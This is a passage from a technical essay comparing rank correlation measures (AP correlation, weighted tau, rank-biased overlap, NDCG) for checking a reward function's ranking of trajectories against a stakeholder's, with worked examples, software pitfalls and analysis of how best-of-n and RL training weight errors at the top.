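Yilmaz and colleagues prove that AP correlation and tau are equal on average when errors are equally likely everywhere in the list. AP correlation is lower than tau when errors are more common towards the top and higher when they are more common towards the bottom, so the difference between the two coefficients hints at where the errors are. Rewards 1 and 2 both have a tau of 0.87, but AP correlation is 0.60 for Reward 1 and 0.92 for Reward 2. The difference is only a hint, because some uneven patterns of error leave the two coefficients equal. For example, Reward 5 has all its errors in the middle, and both coefficients are 0.33.

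The paper's evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems every year. Ranking the systems fully takes many human judgements of documents, so researchers look for methods that need fewer judgements and give nearly the same ranking. One such method judged only the first document each system returned, and its ranking had a tau of 0.73 with the full ranking at TREC 8. But tau was −0.38 among the ten best systems and 0.96 among the ten worst. AP correlation across all the systems was 0.61. When Yilmaz and colleagues reversed both rankings, which moved the errors to the bottom, tau stayed the same and AP correlation rose to 0.76.

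In another case, from TREC 7, tau was 0.95. Many researchers in the field treat two rankings as practically identical when tau is above 0.9, yet the system that the cheap method ranked first was actually 11th best. AP correlation was lower, at 0.86.

### Ties in AP correlation

The original AP correlation assumes that neither list has ties. Urbano and Marrero extended it to handle ties in the two situations that Kendall distinguished for tau-a and tau-b.

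Their τ_ap,a is for a tested list with ties and a true ranking without any. Like tau-a, it averages the coefficient over every possible order of the tied items. Each tied pair again counts as half correct, so the average share for place i is

(c + (i − p)/2) / (i − 1),

where p is the first place that the tied group occupies. To get c, count for each member of the group how many of the items above the group belong above that member, then take the average. This is a rearrangement of Urbano and Marrero's formula. For Reward 3, the shares for places two to six are 0.50, 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.70, and τ_ap,a is 0.51, close to its tau-a of 0.53. A constant reward gets zero.

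Their τ_ap,b, the counterpart of tau-b, leaves out pairs inside a tied group and averages two scores, one computed going down each list. It is also undefined for a constant reward.

The published formula for τ_ap,b wrongly treats some ties as reversals. When the list being read orders a pair that the other list ties, Urbano and Marrero intend the pair to count neither for nor against agreement, but in their formula it adds nothing to the share of correct pairs, just as a reversal would. Counting these pairs as half correct raises τ_ap,b from 0.14 to 0.28 in their six-item example. For Reward 3, reading down the stakeholder's list, the same correction raises it from 0.03 to 0.51.

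τ_ap,a suits a reward check better, for the same reason that tau-a does. It has no rule for stakeholders who are truly indifferent between two drives, a case that Urbano and Marrero leave to future work. Henzgen and Hüllermeier mention a position-weighted coefficient by Plaia, Buscemi and Sciandra that builds on tau-x and might suit them.

### Whose ranking sets the weights

Swapping the two lists changes the AP correlation. Going down the stakeholder's list, the only drive with any errors above it for Reward 4 is the crash, in last place. The shares are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so Reward 4 scores 0.60 instead of 0.09. Reward 5 scores 0.43. Reward 4, which ranks the crash first, now scores higher than Reward 5, which ranks the punctual arrival first, and the same as Reward 1.

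The other weights have the same problem to different degrees. In the table, "product" means Shieh's weights with v = 1/rank, and the other three rows below AP correlation use Vigna's additive weights.

| Weights | Reward 4, stakeholder's ranks | Reward 4, reward's ranks | Reward 4, average | Reward 5, stakeholder's ranks | Reward 5, reward's ranks | Reward 5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
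| AP correlation | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Logarithmic | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic | 0.57 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Product | 0.66 | −0.29 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The stakeholder ranks the crash last, so weights based on the stakeholder's ranking give it little weight wherever the reward function puts it. With hyperbolic weights, the crash contributes 1/6 to each of its five reversed pairs, and together those pairs weigh 3.12 out of 12.25. If the weights follow the reward's ranking instead, the crash is in first place and contributes 1 to each pair. The five pairs then weigh 6.45, more than half of the total, and the score turns negative. Among weights that favour the top of a list, only those based on the reward's ranking give heavy weight to a bad item that the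 reward puts first. Reward 5's score changes much less because its misplaced drives are in the middle of both lists.

Steeper weights don't help if they are based on ranks in the wrong list. When the weights are based on the stakeholder's ranks, Reward 4's correlation rises from 0.40 with logarithmic weights to 0.57 with quadratic ones, even though its error is at the very top of its own list.

Training pushes an agent towards whatever the reward function ranks highest, so if errors near the top are to count for more, they should be errors near the top of the reward function's list. Yilmaz and colleagues' original definition already does this, since it weights errors by their position in the list being tested.

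The two sets of weights are sensitive to opposite faults. The reward function that only drops the punctual arrival from first place to last gives the order B, C, D, E, F, A. With hyperbolic weights, it scores −0.05 by the stakeholder's ranks and 0.49 by its own, the reverse of Reward 4's scores. Averaging the two scores gives 0.22 for both reward functions, just as Spearman's rho gave 0.14 for both. No coefficient that treats the two lists alike can distinguish these faults, because exchanging the lists turns one fault into the other.

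Moving the last item to first place is easy to confuse with moving the first item to last. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, tests several coefficients on a ranking of 1,382 films and describes one test as moving the last film to first place, but the table of ranks shows the best film in last place and every other film one place higher. Both changes give the same scores because swapping the two lists doesn't change the coefficients. Plain tau is 99.7%, and the weighted version is 75.5% with hyperbolic weights and 26.6% with a quadratic form.

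Lombardo's main concern is that a score of zero doesn't always mean chance-level agreement. When a coefficient weights each pair using its ranks in both lists, random orderings no longer average zero. In the film data, a random order scored −27.5% with hyperbolic weights and −52.6% with quadratic ones. Lombardo proposes a correction that moves the average back to zero. Coefficients that take their weights from one list don't need it, because a random ordering gets each pair right half the time, whatever its weight. Vigna averages two such coefficients, which also keeps the average for random orderings at zero.

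### More trajectories can hide a bad first place

Even with the reward's own ranks, the penalty for putting a single bad item first depends on the length of the list. The next table extends Reward 4 to longer lists, with the crash first and every other trajectory in the correct order.

| Trajectories | Plain tau | AP, reward's list | Hyperbolic, reward's ranks | Hyperbolic, average | Quadratic, reward's ranks |
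|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.74 | −0.25 |

With 50 trajectories, a reward function that ranks a crash first but orders the rest correctly gets an AP correlation of 0.82. AP correlation scores each trajectory by the share of those above it that belong there, so the misplaced crash matters less further down the ranking. Quadratic weights keep the score negative because most of their weight stays on the top item. That was a defect when Vigna wanted to compare whole rankings of Wikipedia, but it is useful here. The drawback is that errors elsewhere in the ranking barely affect the score. No coefficient replaces looking at which trajectory the reward function puts first, which takes a few seconds.

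Taking the weights from the reward's ranking is also practical, because that ranking is always complete, apart from ties. A stakeholder who has compared only some pairs may not have ranked the trajectories at all. The reward's ranks still give a weight to every pair the stakeholder did compare, and the statistic only needs to add up those weights. In the earlier example with 12 known pairs, Reward 4's hyperbolic tau is −0.08 when weighted by its own ranks, while its plain tau is 0.33.

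Weights based on the stakeholder's ranks can also detect the misplaced crash if the largest weights go to the bottom of the list. Shieh's coefficient allows weights that favour either end. If the hyperbolic weights run from the stakeholder's worst drive upwards, Reward 4 scores −0.05 again. But Reward 2, which only swaps the crash with the scraped wall, drops to 0.76, while Reward 1 rises to 0.94. This weighting suits a stakeholder who wants bad outcomes in exactly the right order, for example because the agent will sometimes have to choose between them. It is less useful for finding out what a trained agent will prefer, because most of the weight falls on drives that a good agent would avoid anyway.

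### What SciPy computes by default

Most people who calculate a weighted tau will use a library function such as SciPy's *weightedtau*. By default it uses additive hyperbolic weights, treats ties as tau-b does, and averages the results of weighting by each list's ranks. Rewards 4 and 5 therefore score 0.22 and 0.48. The function ranks items that are tied in one list by their order in the other.

Setting *rank* to None makes the weights follow the first list only, so the returns should come first and the stakeholder's scores second. In the documentation's five-item example, swapping the lists changes the result from −0.42 to −0.72, while the default gives −0.57.

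For Shieh's product weights on lists without ties, the documentation recommends setting both *additive* and *rank* to False. Each item's input position then serves as its rank, so the user has to sort the trajectories into the reference order first.

The direction of the scores can also cause mistakes. SciPy gives the highest rank to the largest number, which is correct for returns, but a stakeholder's ordering often arrives as ranks, with 1 for the best. Converting both lists to such ranks moves the heavy weights to the bottom. Reward 1 then scores 0.94 and Reward 2 scores 0.76, when the two scores should be swapped. Plain tau stays the same when both lists change direction, so comparing the result with plain tau won't reveal the mistake.

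*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this confusion. It uses Vigna's coefficient to compare which internal components matter most in two language models, and it reverses the sign of the accuracy scores on the grounds that weighted tau ranks its inputs in ascending order by default. If the calculation used SciPy, the sign change would have given the most weight to the weakest components instead of the strongest.

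Urbano and Marrero wrote the R package *ircor* for AP correlation. Its function for τ_ap,a takes the true ranking first and the tested one second. By default, higher numbers mean better items, so users who enter ranks need to set *decreasing* to FALSE, according to the manual on R-universe.

SciPy returns no p-value for the weighted tau because nobody has worked out how the coefficient is distributed when two rankings are unrelated. Yilmaz and colleagues left the same question open for AP correlation. However, Shieh derived a large-sample distribution for the version with a fixed reference ranking. For a short list, a program can score every possible ordering (720 for six drives) and count how many score at least as high as the reward function's ordering.

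"Weighted tau" can refer to more than one statistic, so a reported value should come with the weights, the rule for combining them and the list that sets the ranks. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Shieh for its weighted tau, while the two studies of language models above cite Vigna. The paper tests whether benchmarks rank six reward models in the same order as the models' results in actual use. One use was to generate 16 answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scored highest. For one existing benchmark, Spearman's rho with these results was 0.09 and the weighted tau was −0.07, so the choice of statistic changed the sign of the agreement.

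## Rank-biased overlap, and why a short fixed list strains it

Weighted tau and AP correlation need two rankings of the same items. Search engines rarely produce such rankings, because researchers cut the long result lists off and a page that one engine returns may be missing from the other's index. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some items. RBO counts shared items instead of pairs and gives the most weight to the top of the lists. The top-weighting is appealing for a reward check, but RBO was designed for lists very unlike six trajectories that both sides rank in full.

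### From overlap to a score

The agreement at depth d, written A_d, is the number of items that appear in the first d places of both lists, divided by d. Reward 4 orders the drives F, A, B, C, D, E, and the stakeholder orders them A to F. Their first items differ, so A₁ = 0. Only A is in the first two places of both lists, so A₂ = 1/2. The remaining agreements are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1.

To combine these numbers, imagine a reader who goes down both lists together. After each depth the reader continues with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p, so the chance of stopping at depth d is (1 − p)pᵈ⁻¹. RBO is the average agreement at the depth where the reader stops:

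RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d, for d from 1 to infinity.

The weights sum to 1, so scores range from 0 for lists with no items in common to 1 for identical lists. The reader gets to depth 1/(1 − p) on average, where p is called the persistence. This depth is 5 at p = 0.8 and 10 at p = 0.9. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014) calls 0.9 a typical choice. When p is close to 0, only the first item matters. When p is close to 1, the weights are almost equal, much as in average overlap, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines as the plain mean of the agreements.

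Real lists stop at some depth k. Webber and colleagues' extrapolated version assumes that the agreement at depth k continues forever, which gives

RBO_ext = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d + pᵏ A_k, with the sum running from 1 to k.

They also give a lower bound, for the case where the unseen items never match, and an upper bound, for the case where they match as early as possible.

### How p divides the weight

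At p = 0.8 the first depth has a weight of 0.2, but the first rank matters more than that, because the item there also counts at every later depth. Chládek (2025), in *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, splits RBO into one contribution per shared item. An item starts to count at the depth where both lists have reached it, so its contribution depends only on the worse of its two ranks. If that rank is r, the contribution is

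K_r = ((1 − p)/p) × [ln(1/(1 − p)) − Σ pᵈ/d], with the sum running from 1 to r − 1.

At p = 0.8, the contributions for ranks 1 to 6 are 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first k contributions sum to the share of the total weight that the first k ranks receive.

| Ranks | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| First 3 | 95% | 73% | 52% | 11% |
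| First 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 72% | 19% |
| First 10 | 100% | 97% | 86% | 27% |

Even at p = 0.99, rank-biased overlap puts almost no weight beyond a search engine's first thousand results. When the list has only six drives, the same p puts 81% of the weight on ranks below the sixth, which don't exist.

### The six drives

For Reward 4 at p = 0.8, the six weighted agreements add up to 0.37. The extrapolated tail adds 0.8⁶ × 1 = 0.26, for a score of 0.64. Every reward function without ties gets the same 0.26, because two lists of the same six drives always agree completely at depth 6.

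This also raises the score of a complete reversal. Its agreements at depths 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 4/5 and 1. The overlap at depths 4 and 5 is unavoidable, since two sets of four drives taken from six must share at least two. The reversal scores 0.44, and no strict ordering can score lower.

| Order by return | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.8, chance set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
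| Reward 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.48 |
| Reward 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| Reward 4 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.977 | 0.05 |
| Reward 5 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.986 | 0.50 |
| Complete reversal | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.964 | −0.44 |
| Average of random orders | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.975 | 0 |

The choice of p can change which reward function scores higher. At p = 0.8, Reward 5, which ranks the scraped wall second, scores slightly higher than Reward 1, which only swaps the two arrivals. Above about p = 0.82, Reward 1 scores higher, and having six drives to rank is no reason to choose 0.8 over 0.85.

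Software defaults come from search, where lists are long. In PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, the default is p = 0.99, which gives a complete reversal of six items an extrapolated score of 0.96. Implementations also differ in how they treat the end of the list. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* describes stopping the sum at a fixed depth. With a depth of 6 and p = 0.8, two identical lists of six then score only 0.74. The *rbstar* toolkit, described in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025), returns a lower and an upper bound, which for the same two lists are 0.90 and 1 because the toolkit allows for further items. Running an unfamiliar implementation on two identical lists is a useful first check of how it treats the end of the list.

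*On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024) removes the imaginary tail. If there are only n items, the sum ends at depth n, and dividing it by 1 − pⁿ makes the weights add up to 1 again. At p = 0.8, Reward 1 then scores 0.73, Reward 4 scores 0.51 and the complete reversal scores 0.25. This is an improvement, but the reversal still doesn't score 0, because the two lists overlap at depths 4 to 6.

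### A baseline for chance

A tau of zero corresponds to random ordering. RBO has no such fixed value, so 0.64 means little until we know the average RBO for random orderings. Dragnev (2024), in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, estimated this average by simulation for lists of equal length without ties. For two lists of 100 items drawn from the same 1,000, the average is about 0.01 at p = 0.9.

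A short formula gives the same averages. In random rankings of the same n items, each item in the first d places of one list has a d/n chance of being in the first d places of the other, so the expected agreement is d/n. Putting this into the extrapolated formula for lists cut off after k places gives

average RBO_ext = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)n).

With k = n = 6 and p = 0.8, the average is 0.738/1.2 = 0.61, so Reward 4's 0.64 is barely better than chance, although it looks respectable on a scale from 0 to 1.

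Subtracting the average from the score and dividing by 1 minus the average sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, as in the last column of the table. This also removes much of the dependence on p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, Reward 4's raw score rises from 0.31 to 0.98, but its rescaled score rises only from −0.02 to 0.09. Kriebel's version gives exactly the same rescaled values. A complete reversal scores −0.44 instead of −1, so a negative score still can't be interpreted in the same way as a negative tau.

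The average alone doesn't show how unusual a score is. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) makes this point about a related search measure and recommends calculating the variance as well. For six drives at p = 0.8, the RBO scores of random orderings have a standard deviation of 0.12. Of the 720 possible orderings, 89 (about one in eight) score at least as high as Reward 1, but only six have a tau as high as Reward 1's. The counts differ because RBO depends so heavily on first place. Of those 89 orderings, 88 put the punctual arrival first, and many of them get most of the rest wrong.

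### Which list has the crash at the top?

Like Spearman's rho and the averaged weighted tau, RBO stays the same when the two lists are swapped. Reward 4 therefore scores 0.64, the same as the reward function that only drops the punctual arrival to last place.

Chládek's contributions show that RBO penalises Reward 4 only because the crash pushes the other drives down. The punctual arrival, for example, contributes 0.20 instead of 0.40. The crash is last on the stakeholder's list, so the worse of its two ranks is 6 wherever the reward function puts it, and its own contribution never changes. The total loss is K₁ − K₆ = 0.36.

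If the reward function moves another drive to first place and keeps the rest in order, the score falls by K₁ − K_r, where r is the stakeholder's rank for that drive. The scores for wrongly promoting B, C, D, E or F are 0.80, 0.72, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.64. Ranking the late arrival first instead of the punctual drive lowers the score by 0.20, and ranking the crash first lowers it by only another 0.16. The scraped wall and the crash get almost the same score. A reward check needs the opposite pattern, because the worst candidates for first place should be the easiest to tell apart.

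*Asymmetric rank-biased overlap* (Roustant and Posse, 2021) describes a patented version that gives the lists separate roles. It assigns descending weights to the items on a reference list and adds up the weights of those also on the test list. As with weighted tau, a crash in first place would lower the score by much only if the reward function's list set the weights.

### Three treatments of ties

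Webber and colleagues dealt with ties only briefly. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) worked out three versions of the measure, each of which interprets ties differently.

- The w-variant, based on Webber and colleagues' suggestion, treats tied items as truly sharing a rank. All of them count from the first place the group occupies, and the agreement is the overlap divided by the average number of items counted on the two lists.
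- The a-variant assumes that the items have an order that nobody knows. It uses the average agreement over every way of breaking the ties, as tau-a does.
- The b-variant makes the same assumption but divides by a smaller number when there are ties, as tau-b does.

Reward 3 ties the two arrivals for first place, so the three variants give different agreements at depth 1. Under the w-variant, the reward's list has two drives at that depth and the stakeholder's has one, so the agreement is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Under the a-variant, it is 0.50, because half of the possible orders of the tied drives put the punctual arrival first. The b-variant divides that 0.50 by √0.5 to get 0.71.

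| Version, p = 0.8 | Reward 3 | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| w: tied items share a rank | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| a: average over possible orders | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| b: corrected for ties | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A constant reward contains no information about the drives, but only the a-variant gives it the chance score of 0.61. The other two variants place it above Reward 4 with no sign of a problem, whereas tau-b would at least be undefined. A score that favours a function for treating all drives as equal is a poor filter for candidate rewards, though one could argue for the w-variant on the grounds that equal returns really are equal ranks.

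Many programs bypass this choice by sorting the items and letting the sorting function break the ties. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties by document identifier inflates RBO, since tied documents then appear in the same order on both lists. A similar error can easily occur in a reward check, because many sorting functions leave tied items in their input order. If the trajectories are stored in the stakeholder's order, a constant reward gets a perfect RBO of 1.

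Even the average can hide a wide range of scores. Corsi and Urbano's later paper, *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (2024), gives procedures for finding the lowest and highest scores that any way of breaking the ties can produce. For Reward 3, these are 0.69 and 1. In the paper's own example, two partly tied lists of six search results have an estimated RBO of 0.69. The unseen items alone could move it between 0.60 and 0.73, but including the ties widens the range to between 0.47 and 0.97. Longer lists reduce the uncertainty from unseen items but not the uncertainty from ties.

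The range can change a decision. Corsi and Urbano compared two versions of a search system on 50 topics, requiring an RBO above 0.99. They found that 44 topics passed when they allowed only for unseen results, but 37 passed when they also allowed for ties. Since the extremes may be very unlikely, Chládek estimates the whole distribution of scores and takes intervals from it. For a handful of trajectories, a program can list every possible order, and Reward 3 has 48.

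The later paper also corrects the a-variant for lists of different lengths and advises against the b-variant altogether. First, the b-variant always gives a list with ties a perfect 1 when compared with itself, even if the average over the possible orders of the tied items is 0.80. Second, it can exceed the score of the most favourable order, as in one example where it gives 0.87 and the best order gives 0.83. Corsi and Urbano say that the same arguments apply to Kendall's tau-b, which would include TAC. The first argument does apply, but the second doesn't, because breaking every tie favourably gives 1 − 2Q/N, and tau-b is never higher than that.

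### Where RBO does fit

Suppose a language model writes 200 answers to a question. A stakeholder picks the best five in order, and the reward function's five highest-scoring answers include only three of them. The stakeholder left 195 answers unranked, so an ordinary tau can't be computed. Fagin and colleagues' penalty-based distances would work, but they don't give extra weight to first place.

If the stakeholder's list is answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the reward's is 2, 87, 1, 140, 3, the agreements at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. At p = 0.8 the extrapolated RBO is 0.46, and the full RBO could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.58 depending on what comes after fifth place. Two random lists of five from this pool would average 0.02, a baseline low enough to make the raw score easy to interpret. The extrapolation here also covers real answers further down the lists.

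Both lists must come from the same pool of answers. If the stakeholder never read answer 87, RBO counts it as a mismatch, just as if the stakeholder had read and rejected it. RBO also can't show whether answers 87 and 140 narrowly missed the stakeholder's list or are terrible. Asking the stakeholder about those two answers would reveal more about the reward function than calculating the score to a second decimal place.

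### Top-k overlap and NDCG

Top-k overlap is the agreement at a single depth, A_k. RBO is a weighted average of these overlaps, which avoids choosing one k. The choice of k matters on a short list. With k = 3, Reward 4 scores 2/3 and Reward 5 scores 1/3, because Reward 4's first three places include both arrivals along with the crash. Rewards 1 and 2 both score 1, since the order within the first three doesn't count. With k = 1, Rewards 2 and 5 score 1 and Rewards 1 and 4 score 0. Random orderings score k/n on average.

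RBO uses only the identity of the items, as Houben (2025), in *Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles*, points out, and ignores how good they are. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses a value, called the gain, for each item. Moffat and colleagues class it as a comparison of a ranking with a set of judged items, not with a second ranking. If g_i is the gain of the item that the reward function puts in place i, then

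DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1),

and NDCG divides this by the DCG of the best possible order.

Suppose the drives A to F have gains of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. NDCG is then 0.96 for Reward 1, 0.93 for Reward 5 and 0.74 for Reward 4. The reward function that only drops the punctual arrival to last place gets 0.89, so NDCG gives different scores to the two faults that RBO scores equally. This is because NDCG discounts by position in the reward function's list but takes its gains from the stakeholder. Random orderings average 0.80, so Reward 4 scores below chance.

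NDCG's weakness is that it needs gains, which a stakeholder ordering doesn't contain. Numbering the drives from 5 to 0 puts equal steps between neighbours, and other choices give other results. With a gain of 1 for each arrival and 0 for everything else, putting the parked car first lowers the score exactly as much as putting the crash first. NDCG is therefore a good option when the stakeholder can say how much better one behaviour is than another, but someone else has to invent the gains if the stakeholder can only rank them.

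## Should agreement at the top count for more?

Weighted tau, AP correlation and RBO let the user count errors near the top for more. The case for doing so in a reward check rests on two premises:

1. People use a reward function to find the behaviour with the highest score. Training does this gradually. Best-of-n sampling does it in one step, by drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest.
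2. Errors lower down the reward's list therefore have little effect on what the agent ends up doing.

If both premises hold, a statistic meant to predict the agent's behaviour should give most of its weight to the top of the reward's list.

### How hard the search pushes

In best-of-2 sampling, the first premise gives no reason to give the top more weight. The two outputs form a random pair, and the better one is chosen exactly when the reward function orders that pair correctly. The success rate is therefore the pairwise accuracy, which counts every pair equally. An agent that draws two of the six drives and takes the higher-scoring one gets the better drive in 10 of the 15 possible pairs under both Reward 4 and Reward 5.

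A larger n separates the two rewards. If the agent draws four of the six drives, it picks the reward's top-ranked drive in 10 of the 15 possible draws, the second in four and the third in one. Under Reward 4, the agent crashes 67% of the time. Under Reward 5, it arrives on time 67% of the time, scrapes the wall 27% of the time and turns back 7% of the time.

For a large pool of outputs, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value of the winner as

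V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true value of outputs whose score is at quantile u. The result depends on the scores only through their ranks, and mostly on the top 1/n of them. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time.

Training can be just as selective. Language models are often trained to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a parameter β sets the size of the penalty. In theory the best trained model multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this to work out which errors matter. They put the true reward and the checked reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means better than 90% of the starting model's outputs. The average true reward after training is then

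∫ t(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), for u from 0 to 1,

where t(u) is the true reward of outputs with score u.

The table applies the formula to two faulty rewards, one that reverses the order of the better half of the outputs and one that reverses the worse half. Each puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, so both have a tau of 0.50. Before training, the average true reward is 0.50.

| β | Weight on the top tenth of scores | Correct reward | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
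|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With light training (β = 1), where the errors fall hardly matters. With hard training, errors in the better half remove most of the gain, while those in the worse half have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly needs to distinguish excellent outputs from merely great ones.

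Their own formula suggests a milder conclusion. If a reward reverses the order of only the best tenth of outputs, its highest-scoring outputs are still in that tenth, so even the hardest training would settle on an output better than 90% of the original ones. The large losses come from mediocre outputs that get top scores. The model also assumes that outputs of equal quality always get equal scores, so it doesn't account for random error.

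Zhang and colleagues' experiments do support paying attention to good outputs. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric (a weighted checklist) for each prompt and refined it after comparing two answers. The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the rubric scores. On all four sets of prompts, rubrics refined on a pair of great answers gave better results than those refined on a pair of good ones. The trained model's win rate against a stronger model was 36.8% instead of 33.5% on one set, and 33.1% instead of 32.8% on another. GPT-4.1 also judged these contests.

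### Errors that do little harm

The second premise treats errors near the top as the costly ones, but the direction of an error also matters. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, consider a reward model that only marks answers right or wrong, with best-of-n choosing among the answers marked right. Let p be the share of answers that are correct and α the share of wrong answers that the model marks right. If the model makes no other mistakes, the chance of picking a correct answer approaches

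p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as n grows, and never exceeds it. Marking right answers wrong only slows progress towards 100%.

Suppose 30% of answers are correct. A lenient model accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, so its ceiling is 68%. A strict model has no ceiling because it accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects half of the correct ones. Somers' D given the true order is 0.80 for the lenient model and 0.50 for the strict one. The lenient model gives better results up to n = 5, but the strict one is better from n = 6.

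Training by policy gradient, the usual way to train language models on rewards, adds another complication. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from how it works in a simple case. Training pushes an output up or down in proportion to its current probability times the gap between its score and the current average score. Two kinds of error are therefore usually benign:

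- Errors among outputs that score below the average do little harm, because training moves away from all of them. The exception is an error that puts the best output there.
- Errors on outputs that the starting model almost never produces have little influence on training.

By this reasoning, Reward 2's swap of the crash and the scraped wall is harmless if the agent's average drive already scores higher than both.

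Some errors in a reward function can even speed up training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely than the best one at the start, the policy shifted towards it and progress stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output −1, the policy moved directly towards the best output. They prove that the delay caused by the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a simple type of policy trained with exact gradients on a single prompt.

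This problem arises in practice with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and another gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward in the same setting, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the others. A stakeholder who prefers one followed instruction to none would agree more closely with partial credit, and no rank statistic would reveal the risk that the model learns only the easier instruction.

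Learning agents pass through middling behaviour, and the rewards for it affect how they end up behaving. This is a reason not to ignore the middle of the list, but it doesn't show that closer agreement there is always better.

Shang and colleagues turn part of this analysis into a statistic called harm-aware accuracy. It counts an incorrectly ordered pair as correct if the worse output scores below the starting model's average. Suppose the agent's average return lies between the second and third drives on each reward's list. Rewards 1 and 2 both have an ordinary accuracy of 0.93, but their harm-aware accuracies are then 0.93 and 1. Rewards 4 and 5 both have an ordinary accuracy of 0.67, but their harm-aware accuracies are 0.67 and 0.80. The statistic gives more weight to the top of the reward's list, and the agent's current behaviour determines where the top begins.

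Another objection is that an agent's behaviour while it learns may matter as well as its final behaviour. A robot that trains in simulation for a month and then works for ten years does nearly all its work using behaviour that the reward ranks near the top. An agent that learns while driving on public roads does real damage with its early attempts, and if conditions keep changing, it may never stop making poor ones. Its lifetime performance therefore also depends on how the reward orders poor and middling behaviour.

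### What rank leaves out

Rewards 1 and 4 both put the wrong drive first. An agent trained on Reward 1 arrives late, and one trained on Reward 4 crashes. Weights based on the reward's ranks give Reward 4 a lower score, but only because the crash is five places out of position. If the sample contained just the punctual arrival and the crash, ranking the crash first would reverse one pair, and it would count the same as ranking a late arrival above the punctual one in another sample of two.

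A rare but disastrous error may barely lower the score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is dangerous, and a reward model ranks it first but orders all other answers correctly. The model gets about 0.2% of pairs wrong, for a tau of 0.996, yet best-of-64 would return a dangerous answer 6% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a small pairwise error on typical outputs does not guarantee a small loss of true reward unless the size of the errors is also limited.

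Score differences give some information about the size of a mistake. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a standard reward model with one trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The second model made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the first model's 433. Its average margin of error, which is how far it scored the worse answer above the better one, was 87% smaller, at 0.50 instead of 3.83. However, the margins are in each model's own units, so a model with a narrower range of scores would have smaller margins even if it made the same mistakes. A margin also measures the model's confidence rather than the harm a mistake would do, which only the stakeholder can judge.

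### How good average agreement can hide a bad top

Top-weighting is useful only if errors near the top differ from errors elsewhere. Otherwise, the whole list gives the best estimate of agreement at the top because it contains more data.

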